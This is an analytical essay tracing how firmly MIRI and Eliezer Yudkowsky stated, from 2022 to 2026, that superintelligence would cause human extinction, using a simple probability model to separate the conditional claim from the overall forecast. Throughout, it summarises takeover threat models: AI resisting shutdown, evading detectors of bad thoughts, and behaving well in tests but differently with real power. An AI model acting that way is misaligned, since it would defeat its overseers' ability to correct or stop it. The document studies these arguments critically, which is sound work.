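# MIRI's near-certainty of human extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

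## MIRI, its claim about superintelligence, and how firmly it was put by 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), the founders first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to studying how to build such a mind without disaster. Nate Soares, its executive director until 2023, is now its president, and Malo Bourgon is its chief executive.

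In 2023 Yudkowsky told a general audience that building superintelligent AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI has since changed its strategy, and he and Soares have published a book on the subject. It is hard to tell whether they are still as sure as he sounded then, partly because how sure they are about what superintelligence would do may differ from how sure they are about what will happen to humanity.

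MIRI uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that substantially surpasses humans at every mental task that matters, including science, strategy and persuasion. Yudkowsky often explains the idea with chess. When Stockfish, a strong chess program, makes a move, a human spectator can't name a better one. The move may not be perfect, but anyone who overrules it will do worse. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity in every decision about what to do next.

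Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, or at least aims compatible with human survival. Yudkowsky's case for its difficulty starts from two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent mind might want almost anything. Instrumental convergence is the idea that minds with very different goals tend to have reason to seek the same means, such as energy, raw materials and freedom from interference. Together, these ideas imply that an AI could be dangerous without malice. An AI that wanted endless quantities of some object of no interest to us would have a use for the matter and energy we live on, and a reason to stop us from building a rival to it. Engineers also can't simply write the right goals in. They adjust an enormous array of numbers until the system's outputs score well, which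 doesn't check what the system is aiming for.

People who worry about this often ask one another for their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2023, Bourgon attended a United States Senate forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for theirs. But the number is hard to interpret unless the speaker says what counts as doom, by when, and on what assumptions. Someone who answers "fifty percent" may think that humanity would have an even chance of surviving superintelligence, or that superintelligence is always fatal but humanity has an even chance of never building it.

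### The conditional claim and the overall forecast

A little algebra keeps these apart. Let *b* be the probability that someone builds superintelligence under present conditions, that is, with methods and precautions like today's. Let *c* be the probability of human extinction if someone does. Let *d* be the probability that AI causes extinction otherwise, perhaps because people took a more careful route to superintelligence and still got it wrong. The overall probability of extinction from AI is then

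P = b·c + (1 − b)·d

The conditional claim is about *c*. The overall forecast is P.

In an invented example, a pessimist sets *c* at 0.98, *d* at 0.02, and *b*, the probability that the AI companies will carry on as they are and succeed, at 0.97. Then P is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02, or about 95 percent. If governments then show an unexpected interest in calling a halt, and the pessimist lowers *b* to 0.85, P becomes 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.02, or about 84 percent. The forecast has dropped by more than eleven points, although the pessimist hasn't changed their mind about what superintelligence would do.

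Since P is a weighted average of *c* and *d*, and *d* is assumed to be small, anyone with a P of 95 percent must have a *c* of at least 95 percent too. A lower P implies nothing about *c*. With the numbers above, a P of at least 95 percent also requires a *b* of at least about 97 percent. Someone who is nearly certain that humanity will die out must therefore also be nearly certain that no treaty, war, financial crash or stubborn engineering obstacle will get in the way.

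Near-certainty here means a stated probability of about 95 percent or more, or wording that allows no realistic exception. A claim has *held* if its author later makes it with the same confidence and under the same conditions. It has *sharpened* if the author has become more confident or dropped conditions, and *softened* if the author has become less confident or added conditions. A claim can soften even if its probability stays the same. Someone who says one year that superintelligence will kill everyone, and the next year that superintelligence built with today's methods will, has softened the claim, even if they give a probability of 98 percent both times. The invented pessimist's conditional claim held while their forecast softened, so *c* and P need separate verdicts.

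### Before ChatGPT

Yudkowsky was already near-certain before the general public had heard of him. In late 2021, in a discussion that MIRI later quoted, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. On April 1, 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he posted an essay on the forum LessWrong under a headline announcing MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even put up much of a fight. He put the chances of survival so low that doubling them would only take them "from 0% to 0%", and argued that people should instead work toward a slightly less shameful end.

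Because of the date, readers could take the essay as a joke, and Yudkowsky played along in the last of its questions and answers. But a colleague soon explained, in a note that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the headline and the last answer were jokes. The rest was what Yudkowsky thought, though he did not mean the zeros literally.

His arithmetic also rules out a survival chance of exactly zero. He proposed to measure dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit. Someone who puts survival at 0.1 percent needs about ten doublings to reach an even chance. If the chance were zero, doubling it would change nothing and no project could add any dignity, which would defeat the purpose of an essay written to keep people working.

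"Death with Dignity" is about P, with almost no conditions attached. Yudkowsky briefly defended a very high *b*, writing that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The one exception he allowed was that his own model might contain a deep mistake that happened to make the problem easier, and he advised readers not to count on it. He also recalled a time when the chances of survival had seemed closer to 50 percent, and said he had fought hardest then. So he had changed his mind considerably, but before the public argument began.

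The audience already knew the reasoning, or was expected to. Two months later, Yudkowsky wrote it down for them in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of forty-three points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth of human thought) would kill everyone. He called the list poorly organized and told anyone who didn't yet accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence to look for a different introduction.

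Here he limited his claim to the techniques people have now, a deadline, and what he called the "first critical try". He argued that when an AI below a certain level of ability misbehaves, its makers can learn from the failure and try again, but that above that level a failure kills everyone. He denied that this made alignment impossible in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

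Without the textbook, engineers have to train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and hope that the good behavior they instill survives once it is strong. Yudkowsky expected that it wouldn't, and his main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only to spread their genes, but once their descendants were intelligent enough to transform their surroundings, they invented contraception. Human abilities carried over even to the Moon, but the "goal" of natural selection did not. He thought there was a general reason for this. Experience corrects a mind's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct goals that matched the makers' wishes in every test and differ from them elsewhere.

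He argued that engineers could not look inside the system to see what it wants, because nobody knows how to read those arrays of numbers well enough. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts, he said, partly reduces the bad thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. Even a clear warning wouldn't show anyone how to build a safe system instead, and a less careful competitor would be a year or two behind.

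Yudkowsky gave no percentage for *c*. He said he would have accepted a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, and that anyone who could get the risk below near-certain death for everybody could probably get it below 5 percent with only a little more effort. On this view, *c* stays close to one until somebody finds a method that really works, and then drops sharply. A steady run of modest results in alignment research would therefore give him little reason to revise *c*, whereas somebody who thinks each result removes some of the danger would revise it every year.

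Much depends on there being only one critical try. In the discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a commenter observed that many alignment researchers expect ability to grow gradually, with plenty of early evidence of misbehavior and smaller disasters before any system could destroy the world. If they are right, people can learn from their failures, and *c* could be well below one. Yudkowsky had tried to answer this objection in the list. He expected rapid gains in ability, and he argued that some of the worst problems would first appear only when an AI really could defeat its makers, so lessons from weaker systems might not apply. This second argument is about how minds change as they grow more capable, and it would need to be right even if the growth were slow. Neither side could test it, because no superintelligence existed.

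Toward the end of the list he moved from *c* to P. He wrote that worlds that survive have a written plan and many people looking for its flaws, and that ours had neither. Near the start, he had argued that humanity could not decide to leave AGI alone, because the hardware was everywhere and restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He granted that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

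### A wider audience in 2023

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and many people suddenly wanted to know where AI was going. Until then, MIRI had mostly done research and outreach to people who might do technical work. Yudkowsky's first big appearance outside that circle was on an episode of a podcast for cryptocurrency investors, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), released on February 20.

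The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to start with ChatGPT and work through an agenda. Yudkowsky put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero, because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He hoped the technology would stall there or one generation later, followed by a ten-year slump in AI, but said this was not his prediction. He expected the catastrophe to start in a research lab, with a system able to write the next AI. The hosts then dropped their agenda because they no longer saw the point of the other questions.

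He stated *c* flatly but gave a reason, which was that "the first powerful AI is evil, nobody knows how to make it good", and that it would kill everybody before anyone found out. The claim therefore applies only if nobody knows how to make the first one good. Adams and Hoffman dropped this condition when they turned the episode into a set of a hundred digital collectibles. In the description of Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die* (2023), they told buyers that according to Yudkowsky it was already too late and humanity was doomed. This was a reasonably fair summary of his overall forecast, given what he had written the previous April, but it did not convey the conditional claim.

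On March 29, 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's response to an open letter that had asked AI labs for a six-month pause. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little. In the milder version of the claim in his article, he wrote that he and many other researchers regard the death of every human being as "the most likely result" if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI in circumstances at all like those in 2023. In the next sentence, he said that he didn't mean some remote chance and called it the obvious thing that would happen. Without that sentence, "most likely" could have meant a probability of 51 percent, or less if there were several other possible results.

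The stronger version comes later: "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." This is a conditional claim, with *c* at or very near one, and so is his closing line that everyone will die, children included, if humanity goes ahead. He also repeated in TIME that surviving such a creation was possible in principle, but said it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from the present one. He thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take thirty years or more, and that the companies would not wait.

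Two days after publication he added a clarification, mainly to deny that he had called for nuclear strikes. It contains both his conditional claim and his overall forecast, so it is the best baseline for comparing his later statements. He restated the conditional claim without the words "most likely", saying that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI "under anything remotely like present conditions, everyone will die". (The 2025 book has nearly the same proviso, judging from the sentence quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*.) He then said that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposed indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and gave his overall forecast as "I expect that we all die."

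Yet he left a gap between the two. If a lot of people woke up one day and decided that they didn't want to die, he wrote, a coalition of countries could act, and then maybe we wouldn't. In the terms used above, he took *c* to be close to one and *b* to be high, but people could lower *b*, and *d* was well below *c*. The previous June he had mentioned a worldwide halt only as the exception that would lift the deadline, in a passage on why nobody could simply choose one, but now he was asking for it. He wrote of "a tiny flash of hope" after friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. If any of his estimates had changed since *AGI Ruin*, it was *b*, and not by much.

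*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week, according to MIRI. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good by calculation and evidence, gathered some early reactions in a thread about the article. One member had sent it to four friends with no connection to the field. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought slowing down made sense if experts took the possibility seriously. Another found the danger intuitive but the article overwrought, with steps missing from its argument. Another member reported that the subject had come up at a White House press briefing. In less than a year, the claim had spread from a forum whose readers knew the jargon to people who were new to the argument and were getting the conclusion with much less of the reasoning.

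Yudkowsky's TED talk that April, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), gave them even less. He had a few days' notice, six minutes and no slides, and he made his case mostly by pointing to what is missing. He said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and that companies will at some point produce something smarter than humanity. His "wild guess" was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. He said that some people find it obvious that building such an AI might go badly and others have all sorts of hopes, but that no hope had both persuaded people widely and stood up to skeptical examination. When the host asked why an AI would turn on us, he described things it "could" do, such as killing everyone as a side effect of using up the planet's resources. TED's description of the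 talk, released with the recording in July, hedged twice by saying that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all".

The talk probably reflects a choice of emphasis, although on its own it would suggest a *c* some way below near-certainty. He gave it within weeks of the article and did not mention any discovery or argument that had changed his mind. A speaker with six minutes and a skeptical room can ask the other side for its evidence more easily than he can prove that everyone will die. The same caution applies to any later interview in which he sounds milder or harsher.

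### The numbers people remember

Not everyone at MIRI was as certain as Yudkowsky. When a colleague surveyed the institute's researchers in 2021, only five replied, and they put the probability of a disastrous outcome at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Five replies are too few to establish what the typical MIRI researcher thought, but they show that some researchers there saw about a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster.

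Soares's view is harder to establish. In 2014 the *Financial Times* paraphrased him as giving a 5 percent chance that people would manage to program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to the account that he and Yudkowsky endorsed in 2022, he grew more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, putting the chance of success in double digits, then less hopeful again as the politics got worse and some of the key people impressed him less. In December 2020 he himself wrote that the line of research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", but he was assessing a research program, not the overall chance of success. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up session to the podcast in early 2023, Adams asks Yudkowsky about the remark "We've given up hope, but not the fight" and tentatively attributes it to an executive director at MIRI, which was Soares's job at the time. However,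 a commenter on MIRI's 2024 update believed that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had never flatly said that alignment is extremely difficult.

None of this evidence includes a percentage from Soares himself for 2021 to 2023. He was pessimistic, and he stood by a description of MIRI's research leadership as believing that humanity had a very low chance of success. But if he names a figure in 2025, there is no earlier figure of his to compare it with, so any claim that he has personally sharpened or softened his position will have to rest on his wording.

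The well-known figure for Yudkowsky is problematic because he gave no probability in TIME and readers supplied one. A participant in the *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thread, who strongly disagreed with him, took him to believe that "p(doom | business as usual)" was above 99 percent. The expression means the probability of doom given business as usual, so this critic at least attributed a conditional claim to him.

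The figure most reliably attributed to Yudkowsky himself first appeared in print in September 2025, in Kevin Roose's *New York Times* profile of him. In DT Next's reprint, *DoomsdAI*, Roose recalls that Yudkowsky told him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing him. Roose doesn't date the meeting. He was writing about AI before ChatGPT came out, so the meeting could have taken place before or after the TIME article, and the figure can't safely be treated as Yudkowsky's estimate for 2023.

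It is also unclear which probability Yudkowsky was giving. A 99.5 percent chance that AI will kill a particular journalist sounds like an overall forecast, and a very demanding one, since it has to come true within the journalist's lifetime. With *d* at 0.02, P can reach 99.5 percent only if *b* is about that high too, even when *c* is one. Yudkowsky would have to have been as sure that nobody would stop the companies as he was that superintelligence kills. "Death with Dignity" suggests he may well have been. But if he meant, as people often do in conversation, that this will happen unless somebody intervenes, then 99.5 percent was his value for *c*. With that *c* and a 15 percent chance of a halt, the overall forecast would be about 85 percent.

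## MIRI's own documents from the 2024 change of strategy

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published its first strategy update in three years. MIRI expected human extinction once people lost control of AI systems smarter than themselves, and thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent it. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward such systems, which it would promote by explaining the danger to a wide audience. It would continue its research, probably as a lower priority.

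Bourgon explained that MIRI turned to governments because it had lost some of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and gained some hope that governments might act. These reasons were narrower than a loss of certainty about extinction. Until recently, MIRI had found the difficulties of negotiating and enforcing a worldwide halt so obvious that it placed much more hope in alignment research, despite how little that research had achieved. But the public had taken Yudkowsky's podcast and his TIME article better than MIRI expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, had voiced alarm, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon wrote that the outlook was still bleak, but "a little less bleak" than a year before.

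He also reported, as bad news, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. They now thought it more plausible that people could build an AI able to destroy the world with few or no further advances in algorithms.

In the formula for P, the overall forecast, these changes mainly affect *b*, the probability that someone builds superintelligence under present conditions. Stronger models raise *b*. So does less hope in alignment research, because the companies become less likely to have better methods by the time they succeed. A better chance of a halt lowers it. Since Bourgon thought the outlook had improved slightly on balance, the better chance of a halt must have outweighed the other effects. The resulting fall in *b* lowered P, and *c* need not have changed.

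MIRI's estimate of the probability of human extinction can't have fallen far, however. Bourgon wrote that the policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

His pessimism about technical work did not persuade one commenter, who guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever attacked the alignment problem with original ideas. Many of them had similar intellectual backgrounds, and the commenter thought their failure was weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken assumption about absolute rest, until Einstein dropped it. The analogy shows that a field can look hopeless shortly before a breakthrough, but it gives no reason to expect one by any particular date, and MIRI's claim was about solving alignment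 in time.

### The poll, the dissent and the worry about credibility

In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their median answer was 9 years and their mean was 14.6. The majority answered less than ten years, but one answered 52. Bourgon didn't give the number of replies. If there were ten, the mean without the 52-year answer would be about 10.4.

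The poll is about dates, so it bears on *b*. If AGI is nine years away, governments have to agree on a halt quickly. The researcher who answered 52 years could accept the conditional claim and still be fairly hopeful, because engineers may have abandoned the methods it applies to by then.

Bourgon included a dissent from a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote. Thiergart did not dispute the danger, and she agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she thought MIRI's longer-run advantage lay in research. She wanted more empirical work, and more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. She also wanted MIRI to aim its arguments at scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers in the labs, and to rely less on philosophical arguments for the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing the labs to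 achieve more than regulation.

According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people. For them, the "present conditions" in the conditional claim therefore include current human intelligence. A well-funded, careful and well-run alignment project staffed by unenhanced geniuses would still fall under the claim, or nearly so.

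In the comments, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, worried about what would happen under the new strategy if MIRI told everybody that alignment was hard and alignment then appeared to make progress. Whether the progress was real or fake in a way that most people couldn't detect, MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that they could no longer switch to other arguments about the risks of AI. A commenter called orthonormal replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other topics too.

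Rob Bensinger of MIRI had drafted almost the same reply. He wrote that he was not nervous about relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and that without it he would be much less keen on government intervention. This links the policy to the conditional claim. If MIRI had quietly lowered its *c*, it would have had less reason to ask for a halt, so the change of strategy is mild evidence that *c* had stayed high.

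Bensinger also denied that MIRI was relying entirely on the difficulty of alignment. He argued that policymakers can fairly easily find strong evidence that the problem is unsolved, that experts don't agree on how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. He thought they would find it much harder to confirm that a solution is probably generations away. He noted that Yudkowsky's TED talk and TIME article call alignment an open problem without saying exactly how hard Yudkowsky thinks it is. When MIRI's public wording is milder than near-certainty, its writers may have chosen a claim that outsiders can check.

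### The communications strategy of May 2024

In May, MIRI's communications manager explained the institute's new communications strategy. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and believed that nothing less would stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. In the meantime, it asked for an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to halt dangerous development if governments later decided to.

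Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up credibility. MIRI declined, mainly because it thought only the full message could motivate anyone to take the drastic measures it was asking for. It also thought that plenty of other organizations already offered a watered-down message, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Audiences, it believed, were numb to ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them.

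That last reason makes it harder to work out MIRI's beliefs from its publications. If only the strongest version gets results, a writer who has become slightly less sure still has a motive to use it. MIRI did promise to tell the truth as it knew it, and said it wanted technical audiences to scrutinize it. But a campaign that prides itself on a "clear and uncomplicated agenda" is unlikely to announce a small drop in confidence, say from 98 percent to 93.

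The strategy contains an important condition in a single adjective. Lawmakers have to understand, MIRI wrote, that building *misaligned* smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone, including their children. Let *m* be the probability that a superintelligence built under present conditions is misaligned, and *k* the probability that a misaligned one kills everyone. If an aligned one spares us, then

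c = m·k

MIRI's sentence sets *k* at one but gives no estimate of *m*. The January update had given one by calling success in alignment research very unlikely. Both *m* and *k* must be extremely high for their product, *c*, to count as near-certainty. If each is 95 percent, *c* is only about 90 percent. Raising *c* to 95 percent would take around 97.5 percent for each.

Technical readers took up the invitation to scrutinize MIRI. One commenter understood several people there to believe that doom was more than 80 percent likely this century without a global pause; the commenter's own estimate was below 20 percent. The commenter complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predicted anything that would happen before doom, so nobody could test their theory. A defender replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another reader agreed but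 noted that people who predict the climate of 2100 also predict the climate of 2040 and 2070. The strategy offered no such intermediate forecasts, so its readers could not say what observation should lower *c*.

MIRI planned a new website, "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for everything the book would have to leave out. It did not plan to make Yudkowsky more famous, "quite the opposite". It was already short of his time, energy and endurance, and it hoped to invest heavily in a different spokesperson if it could find the right one. The public had heard the claim mainly from Yudkowsky in 2023, but from 2024 on MIRI's staff would write more of the material.

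### Money and the old research programs

At the end of 2024 MIRI reported that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It now considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international government effort to suspend frontier research. Later in the same document, in a sketch of the case it might make to donors, it called superintelligence only "likely" to cause such a catastrophe if people build it before they are ready. The difference presumably doesn't reflect a change of view, so a single adverb in one of these documents is weak evidence of how confident MIRI was.

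Budgets and staffing are harder to change for show. MIRI had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020, but in January 2024 Bourgon still planned to expand the research team. Agent Foundations was MIRI's mathematical research on how an idealized agent would reason and pursue goals. A reader commenting on MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) wished the new Agent Foundations team and MIRI well as if they were now separate. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI (2025) mentioned only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house.

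Communications and technical governance had replaced it. The communications team had about seven full-time members by the end of 2025, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. The governance researchers studied questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power behind advanced AI. Their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways that countries might respond to advanced AI and favored building an off switch that would lead to a coordinated halt. This work is close to the technical support for regulation that Thiergart had asked for, although MIRI also made the public appeals she had doubted.

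For 2026, MIRI projected spending of about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which by then largely meant governance research. An organization that expected alignment research to succeed in time would be unlikely to have cut most of its own. The spending therefore confirms that MIRI meant what it said about the prospects of technical work (*m*), but it doesn't show how MIRI would rate *k*.

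### "The Problem"

*The Problem* is an introduction for newcomers that MIRI put on its website in February 2025. Bensinger wrote most of it, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. MIRI posted it on LessWrong that August, a month before the book came out, and said it had been written independently of the book. *The Problem* makes five points.

They began by arguing that nothing stops AI at the human level. The width of the birth canal limits the size of a human brain, whereas engineers can often make an AI larger by connecting more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. Engineers can also redesign software quickly, and an AI that is good at AI research could help redesign itself. They concluded that AI was unlikely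 to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

Next, they argued that a superintelligence would very likely behave as if it had goals, because anything that completes long, complicated tasks must keep finding ways around unexpected obstacles. This doesn't require human-like feelings or desires. The chess engine Stockfish has none, yet it adapts to whatever its opponent does and keeps playing to win. If an AI pursues a goal in this way, a person who wants to change the goal or switch the AI off is another obstacle.

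The third point was that the AI's goals would very likely be wrong. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful AI to pursue. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the AI, and the writers considered it more basic. They argued that training for good behavior doesn't solve it, just as training a tiger not to eat its trainers doesn't teach it to care whether they live. They also argued that developers can't safely test whether an AI has the chosen goal or only behaves well, since watching someone play a board game won't show how they would use real power. The writers thought that if people build superintelligence within the next decade, their odds of aligning it are "extraordinarily low".

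Fourth, the writers argued that an AI with the wrong goals would be lethal. The usual reasons are that it could use our resources and that we could build a rival to it. The writers added that even an AI that didn't regard us as a threat might build factories whose waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some economists' reasoning suggests a stronger party still gains by trading with a weaker one, and so might keep it around. The writers answered that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over, and that people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars. To argue that an AI could defeat us, they asked readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than we do. These scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although slow experiments would hold them back somewhat.

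Finally, they argued that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

In the notation above, the arguments about goals support a high *m*, those about ability and lethality support a high *k*, and the closing appeal is meant to lower *b*. An objection to one link does not refute the others, but *c* cannot exceed the lower of *m* and *k*.

The writers concluded that if researchers build superintelligence while their methods and understanding are at all like today's, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In ordinary English, someone can expect an outcome they consider 70 percent likely, so this is weaker than Yudkowsky's flat statement in 2023 that everyone will die. But the writers also gave a number, which was unusual for MIRI. Without "an aggressive near-term policy response", MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction "upward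 of 90%".

This probability assumes that governments don't step in, but not that anyone succeeds in building superintelligence. If the companies have a 95 percent chance of success without government intervention, and the risk of extinction is 2 percent if they fail, then an extinction probability of exactly 90 percent requires a *c* of nearly 95 percent. "Upward of" allows anything higher. The leaders could all have had 99 percent in mind, or they could have disagreed and settled on a figure they could all accept. The figure is therefore compatible with near-certainty about *c* but doesn't establish that they held that view.

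In the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*, one reader quoted a passage claiming that AI far outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The reader listed counterexamples, including chess, essay writing and code. A defender agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and said that computers played chess at a human level in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman.

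The concession matters for *c*. Critics argued that if AI stays near the human level for a few years, people can study it, use it for alignment research and prepare for what comes next. One critic thought that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, and put the overall chance of a takeover at about 35 percent. The MIRI side replied that nobody can confidently predict what such a window would look like, and repeated the argument from *AGI Ruin* that lessons from weaker AIs might not carry over to stronger ones. The essay had thus exaggerated a reason to expect fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, and MIRI then denied that the essay's conclusion depended on it. If MIRI is right about that, the exaggeration weakens only one paragraph. But for critics who think those years would make the difference, the essay's argument is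 missing its most important step.

### Wording from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, MIRI (2024) issued a short briefing for policymakers that said "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", a year before the book of that name. The heading called superintelligence an "imminent risk" of human extinction. A later version, *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, kept the slogan and made the stronger claim that extinction is the "default consequence" of superintelligence. But MIRI also weakened a sentence lower down. The 2024 briefing said a superintelligence that doesn't value us "will end us", while the revision said one without worthwhile goals "would be very likely to cause our extinction".

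These edits go in opposite directions, and the simplest explanation is that somebody was trying to write more carefully. But "very likely" is not certain, so by the same arithmetic as before, a conclusion that depends on two very likely steps is less likely than either step. Taken literally, the revised briefing supports a *c* somewhat lower than its slogan implies.

In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI reprinted the book's conditional claim, which states flatly that everyone will die, and added that "the situation is not hopeless" because people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence. A May post by MIRI (2026) opens more mildly, calling "catastrophe" the "most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In July 2026, MIRI's site still carried "The Problem" with its sentence about extinction and its 90 percent figure unchanged. The only difference from the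 LessWrong copy near those passages is that the site's version omits the word "vastly" from the passage on games.

MIRI's About page calls extinction "the default outcome" and, two sentences later, "a live possibility". In August 2026, MIRI's home page called it "the most likely outcome" if anyone develops and deploys superintelligence soon using methods even remotely like current ones. Yudkowsky had ruled out a mild reading of almost the same phrase in TIME. MIRI follows the phrase on its home page by calling the claim bold, which leaves more room for a mild reading.

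The wording changed from document to document but shows no trend. Strong and mild versions appear in the same year and sometimes on the same page. The condition about current methods was already in Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, and it appears in 2025 and 2026 wherever MIRI states the claim with any care, so MIRI didn't add it later as a retreat.

All of these texts are also compromises to some degree. A MIRI writer who defended "The Problem" on LessWrong described themselves as the biggest outlier in the organization, said they would have approached the essay differently alone, and called it an "opening argument". In the fall of 2026 MIRI published a policy statement about the extinction threat by Aaron Scher, a governance researcher. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on MIRI's behalf, but they could have done so without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

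Some of the documents also asked for money. Donors won't give unless they think a risk is serious and can still be averted, so a fundraiser has reason to combine a dire warning about what will happen without a halt with a forecast that leaves some hope. MIRI did this in December 2025, when it was $6 million short of its target for reserves. It raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds. Then, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. But a year earlier, when MIRI had $16 million in reserve, had dropped its plans for a fundraiser and told readers it had no urgent need of funds, it still called catastrophe extremely likely without a halt. The need for money may have affected how MIRI presented its hope, but it doesn't explain the pessimism. The only figure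 MIRI's leaders published for the likelihood of extinction was a lower bound, and they did not say which of them would have gone higher.

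## What the 2025 book asserts and under what conditions

The short book that MIRI had planned in 2024, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on September 16, 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) spend six chapters arguing that a superintelligence would kill everyone and three telling a story in which this happens. In the remaining chapters, they explain why they expect engineers to fail and what they want governments to do. MIRI's communications team also put together a much longer online supplement that answers objections chapter by chapter, but Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that they meant the book to cover the entire core argument without it.

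### From smarter machines to extinction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats intelligence as two skills. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a chosen result. We can't judge how well someone steers without knowing their goal. A driver who ends up at a supermarket has succeeded if they wanted groceries, but failed if they were looking for an emergency room. Skill at steering is therefore separate from the choice of destination, an idea known as the orthogonality thesis, though the book doesn't use that name. A superintelligence would be far better than humans at almost every kind of prediction and steering.

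The book argues that machines can become this good because nothing in the known laws of physics prevents them from outdoing a brain. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Peter Wildeford's reply to a critical review, summarizes the argument and gives the examples of chess and Go, where programs caught up with the best human players and kept improving. The book concedes that language models still lacked something. It calls OpenAI's o1 "shallow" beside a twelve-year-old, even though o1 knew more than any single person. It predicts that the gap will close, perhaps through a fast takeoff. Self-improvement would eventually run into physical limits, but the book points out that a supernova does too, and still gets hot enough to vaporize nearby planets.

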